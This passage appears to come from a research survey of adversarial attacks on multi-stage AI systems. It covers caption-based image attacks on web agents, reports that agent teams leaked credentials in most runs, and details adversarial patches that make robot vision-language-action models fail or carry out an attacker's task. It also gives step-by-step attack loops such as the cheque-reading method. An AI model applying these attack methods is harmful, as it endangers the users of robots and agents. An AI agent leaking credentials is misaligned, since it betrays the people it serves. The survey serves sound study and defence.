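The "both attacked" column is also more realistic if every component gets its captions from the same captioner, because a single altered picture then reaches all of them. The evaluator would need its own source of information about the page to provide the protection shown in the "only the policy attacked" column.

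Removing the captioner blocks the most effective image attack, but captioners usually help agents with ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the captioner and having GPT-4o caption every picture separately, replacing any caption that disagreed with its own. The captioner attack then almost never worked. This check needs many more calls to GPT-4o, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. The CLIP attack corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so an attacker could also target the check itself. Telling the policy to trust the picture over the text didn't help.

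Newer agents often divide work among several language models. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested whether web agents would give away credentials. GPT-5.4 did so in 11% of runs as a single agent and in 69% as a team of agents, but the effect of using a team varied between models.

### Robots: disturbing what the encoder sees

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In OpenVLA, an open model that researchers often attack, an image encoder turns small squares of each image into vectors called embeddings. A projector converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the instruction. The language model then predicts the arm's next movement.

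Early patch attacks on VLAs targeted that movement. One of them, UADA, pushes the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead designed the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which stops at the embeddings. If pᵢ is the embedding of the i-th square in the clean image and pᵢ′ its embedding with the patch in view, the main part of the objective is to maximise

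−(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, pᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, pⱼ′)/τ) ]

where N is the number of squares and τ is a constant. The value grows as each square's new embedding becomes less similar to its old one than the embeddings of other squares are. A smaller term changes how the embeddings line up with the words of the instruction.

The researchers tested the patches, which covered 5% of the image, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up and placing objects. Averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA failed 25% of the time with no patch, 47% with a patch of random noise, 97% under UADA, and 100% under EDPA.

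EDPA only pushes the representation away from its clean value, an objective that did badly against Embodied Active Defense. It probably works here because making a robot arm fail is easy. The arm has to move precisely for many steps, with no GPS target or tracker to correct its course, so almost any persistent error will ruin the task. Even random noise nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0, two other VLAs that also use a wrist camera, were harder to disrupt. EDPA raised the average failure rate from 3% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 15% to 46% for π0. Xu and colleagues made separate patches for the two cameras, which an attacker with one printed poster couldn't do.

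They also noticed that the patches looked like robot arms, and suggest the encoders overfitted to the arm in their training images. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports this idea. When an attack had to leave the encoder's features of the robot unchanged, it was about as weak as a patch of random noise.

### How much the attacker needs to know

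UADA needs the weights of the encoder and the language model to compute gradients, and it relies on how OpenVLA represents actions as numbers. EDPA needs only the encoder's weights and no information about the robot. But an attack on the final action doesn't always need weights. One version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) only submits images and instructions to the VLA and observes the actions it predicts.

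EDPA also needs more access than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues made each patch with the encoder of the model they were attacking. Companies often build a VLA by fine-tuning a public vision-language model, and they may keep the final encoder private. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran EDPA using only Prismatic-7B, the public model from which OpenVLA descends. OpenVLA then failed 54% of the time, barely more than the 51% under random noise. The two teams' settings differ, but 54% is far below the 100% that Xu and colleagues reported.

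An attacker who targets a robot's final action and wants a particular outcome may need more than the model's weights. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The obvious method is to record the robot doing the attacker's task and search for a perturbation that reproduces those actions on the recorded images. In one example, three perturbations made this way matched the recorded actions more closely than the researchers' own perturbation did, but all three failed when the robot moved.

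Once the robot deviates slightly, it sees images that aren't in the recording. Ye and colleagues therefore run the robot with the current perturbation, record the states it reaches, and compute the actions the same VLA would output in those states if given the attacker's instruction. They adjust the perturbation to produce those actions, concentrating on the point where progress stopped, and repeat. This requires full access to the weights and many practice runs. Matching recorded actions was a poor proxy even though the action is the VLA's last output, so scrambling an encoder's output would be an even less promising way to make a robot complete a chosen task.

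### Transfer to models the attacker has never seen

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared earlier action attacks with a patch that mainly targets the encoder and projector. They made every patch on OpenVLA and then tested it on other models. The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO. For the earlier action attacks, it shows the best of six versions for each model.

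| Model attacked | No patch | Best action attack | Patch by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, weights known | 23.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 1.8% | 58.8% | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | 3.0% | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| π0 | 8.0% | 11.5% | 14.0% |

When the attacker knew the model's weights, the choice of target hardly mattered. On models related to OpenVLA that the attacker had not seen, the patch aimed at the features did much more damage. It barely transferred to π0, which has a different architecture and training data, and its advantage there was about ten runs out of 400.

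Besides attacking the encoder, the patch is designed to draw the language model's attention and to carry a misleading meaning. These additions contributed little. In a harder version of the test, with patches made from real-world images, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 61.5% under the full attack. It rose to 62.5% without the attention term and to 85.8% without the feature objective.

Lu and colleagues explain the transfer with a linear map between the features of different models. If Δz is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and Δg the change in the target's, then

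‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ_min is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change, and ε bounds the part that the map doesn't capture. The researchers found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The inequality guarantees a change in the target only if σ_min isn't close to zero, and the 65% figure can't establish that. The inequality also doesn't determine whether the change makes the robot fail.

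A later attack suggests that the encoder isn't always the best target for transfer. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) disturb the last hidden layer before the action. They made their patch on FastWAM, one of a newer class of policies that can predict how a scene will change, and tested it on another policy, LaWAM. One version made LaWAM fail 58% of the time, compared with 19% for a patch made with Lu and colleagues' method and 8% for random noise.

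This is still an attack on an internal representation, since it doesn't specify a wrong action. But the attacker needs a complete surrogate policy to compute the patch. Perhaps features this late in the network transfer well because they contain mostly what the robot needs to act, so the patch alters fewer details that don't affect the policy's output.

### Why a shared encoder attracts attackers

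Training a good image encoder takes a lot of data, so robot developers usually start from a public one. An attacker can download the same weights and design a patch that fools the encoder, and that patch may work on many robots built from it. The attacker can do this without querying those robots, so a company that monitors queries to its model would see nothing unusual.

Pang and colleagues designed new attacks that need access only to the public model a VLA was built from. The best one scrambles the visual information at the projector's output and removes traces of the objects and positions named in the instruction from a deeper layer. OpenVLA and UniVLA were both built from Prismatic-7B, and a patch made on that model raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 51% under random noise to 67%, and UniVLA's from 32% to 54%.

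They also made patches for OpenVLA on two models that aren't its ancestors:

| Model used to make the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | – | 51.0% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Neither the language model nor the full image encoder | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | The language model | 56.2% |
| Prismatic-7B | Both | 66.8% |

Sharing only the language model helped a little, and sharing the image encoder as well helped much more. No surrogate shared only the encoder, so the test can't show how much the encoder contributes by itself.

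The attack had almost no effect on π0.5, a descendant of PaliGemma-3B. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Training π0.5 changed many of PaliGemma's weights, and π0.5 generates movements by repeatedly refining a noisy draft, which may smooth out the disturbance. The first reason is more convincing, because π0 generates movements in a similar way and EDPA still made it fail 46% of the time when the attacker had π0's own encoder. UADA, made on OpenVLA, caused π0.5 to fail up to 17% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the attacks on PaliGemma. An ancestor's encoder is a good target only if the robot's developers have left it largely intact.

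Developers can also take advantage of the shared encoder. Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's encoder, so that it would give the same embeddings with and without EDPA patches. The failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 66%, with little change on ordinary images. Under UADA, the action attack, it fell only from 97% to 78%, which made UADA the stronger attack against the retrained encoder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, found that such a change to the encoder, learned on some tasks, also protects models trained for others. On a real robot, it raised the success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

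### When an early stage erases the attack

An encoder comes near the start of the pipeline, so little can interfere with a perturbation before it gets there. When an attacker knows only a later model, the earlier stages can interfere with the perturbation before it reaches that model. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) studied a system that reads the amount on a handwritten cheque. CRAFT, a text detector, finds the amount and crops the image around it, and a second model reads the number in the crop.

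The attacker has weights for part of the reading model but can only run the text detector and look at its output. The attacker can easily change the pixels inside the crop, but once they are pasted back into the cheque, the detector may draw its box slightly differently and pass the reading model a crop on which the perturbation no longer works.

Keep on Swimming deals with this by checking the detector as it goes:

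1. The attacker runs the detector on the cheque and takes the crop.
2. They use several gradient steps to push the reading model towards a chosen amount.
3. They paste the altered crop back into the cheque and run the whole system.
4. If the system reads the chosen amount, the attack is finished. If it doesn't but the box hasn't moved, they continue with the same crop.
5. If the box has moved, they take the new crop, which still contains most of the earlier changes, and carry on from there.

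While the box stays still, cropping only copies pixels, so pasting the changes back applies the exact gradient. The method leaves out only how the pixels affect the box's position, and it corrects for that by running the real detector. BPDA follows the same principle.

The researchers compared three attacks on 20 cheques. Each error is the average number of characters one would have to change to turn the system's reading into the attacker's amount.

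| Attack | Success | Error on the crop | Error on the full cheque | Time per cheque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model only | 5% (1/20) | 0.7 | 4.8 | 50 s |
| Average over ten random crops (EOT) | 25% (5/20) | 0.85 | 2.25 | 375 s |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% (16/20) | 0.05 | 1.1 | 85 s |

The simplest attack nearly worked on the crop but almost always failed on the full cheque, so the detector caused the failure. Keep on Swimming has to work only for the box that the detector draws, while averaging over random crops makes the perturbation robust to many boxes that would never occur.

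Twenty cheques are a small sample, but a difference of 16 to 5 is hard to explain by chance. Part of the gain presumably comes from running the detector during the search, which the other two attacks didn't do. Collado and Stangl also tried an end-to-end attack that used only the system's final output and no gradients. It made the system read the chosen amount, but the changes to the cheque were far too obvious to be useful.

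The method also needs an early stage whose output the attacker can put back into the original input. A stage that crops the image meets this condition, as would a language model that picks out quotations from a document for a second model to read. A captioner doesn't, because the attacker can't paste an altered caption back into an image. To fool a web agent's policy through its captioner, the attacker would still have to find pixels that produce that caption.
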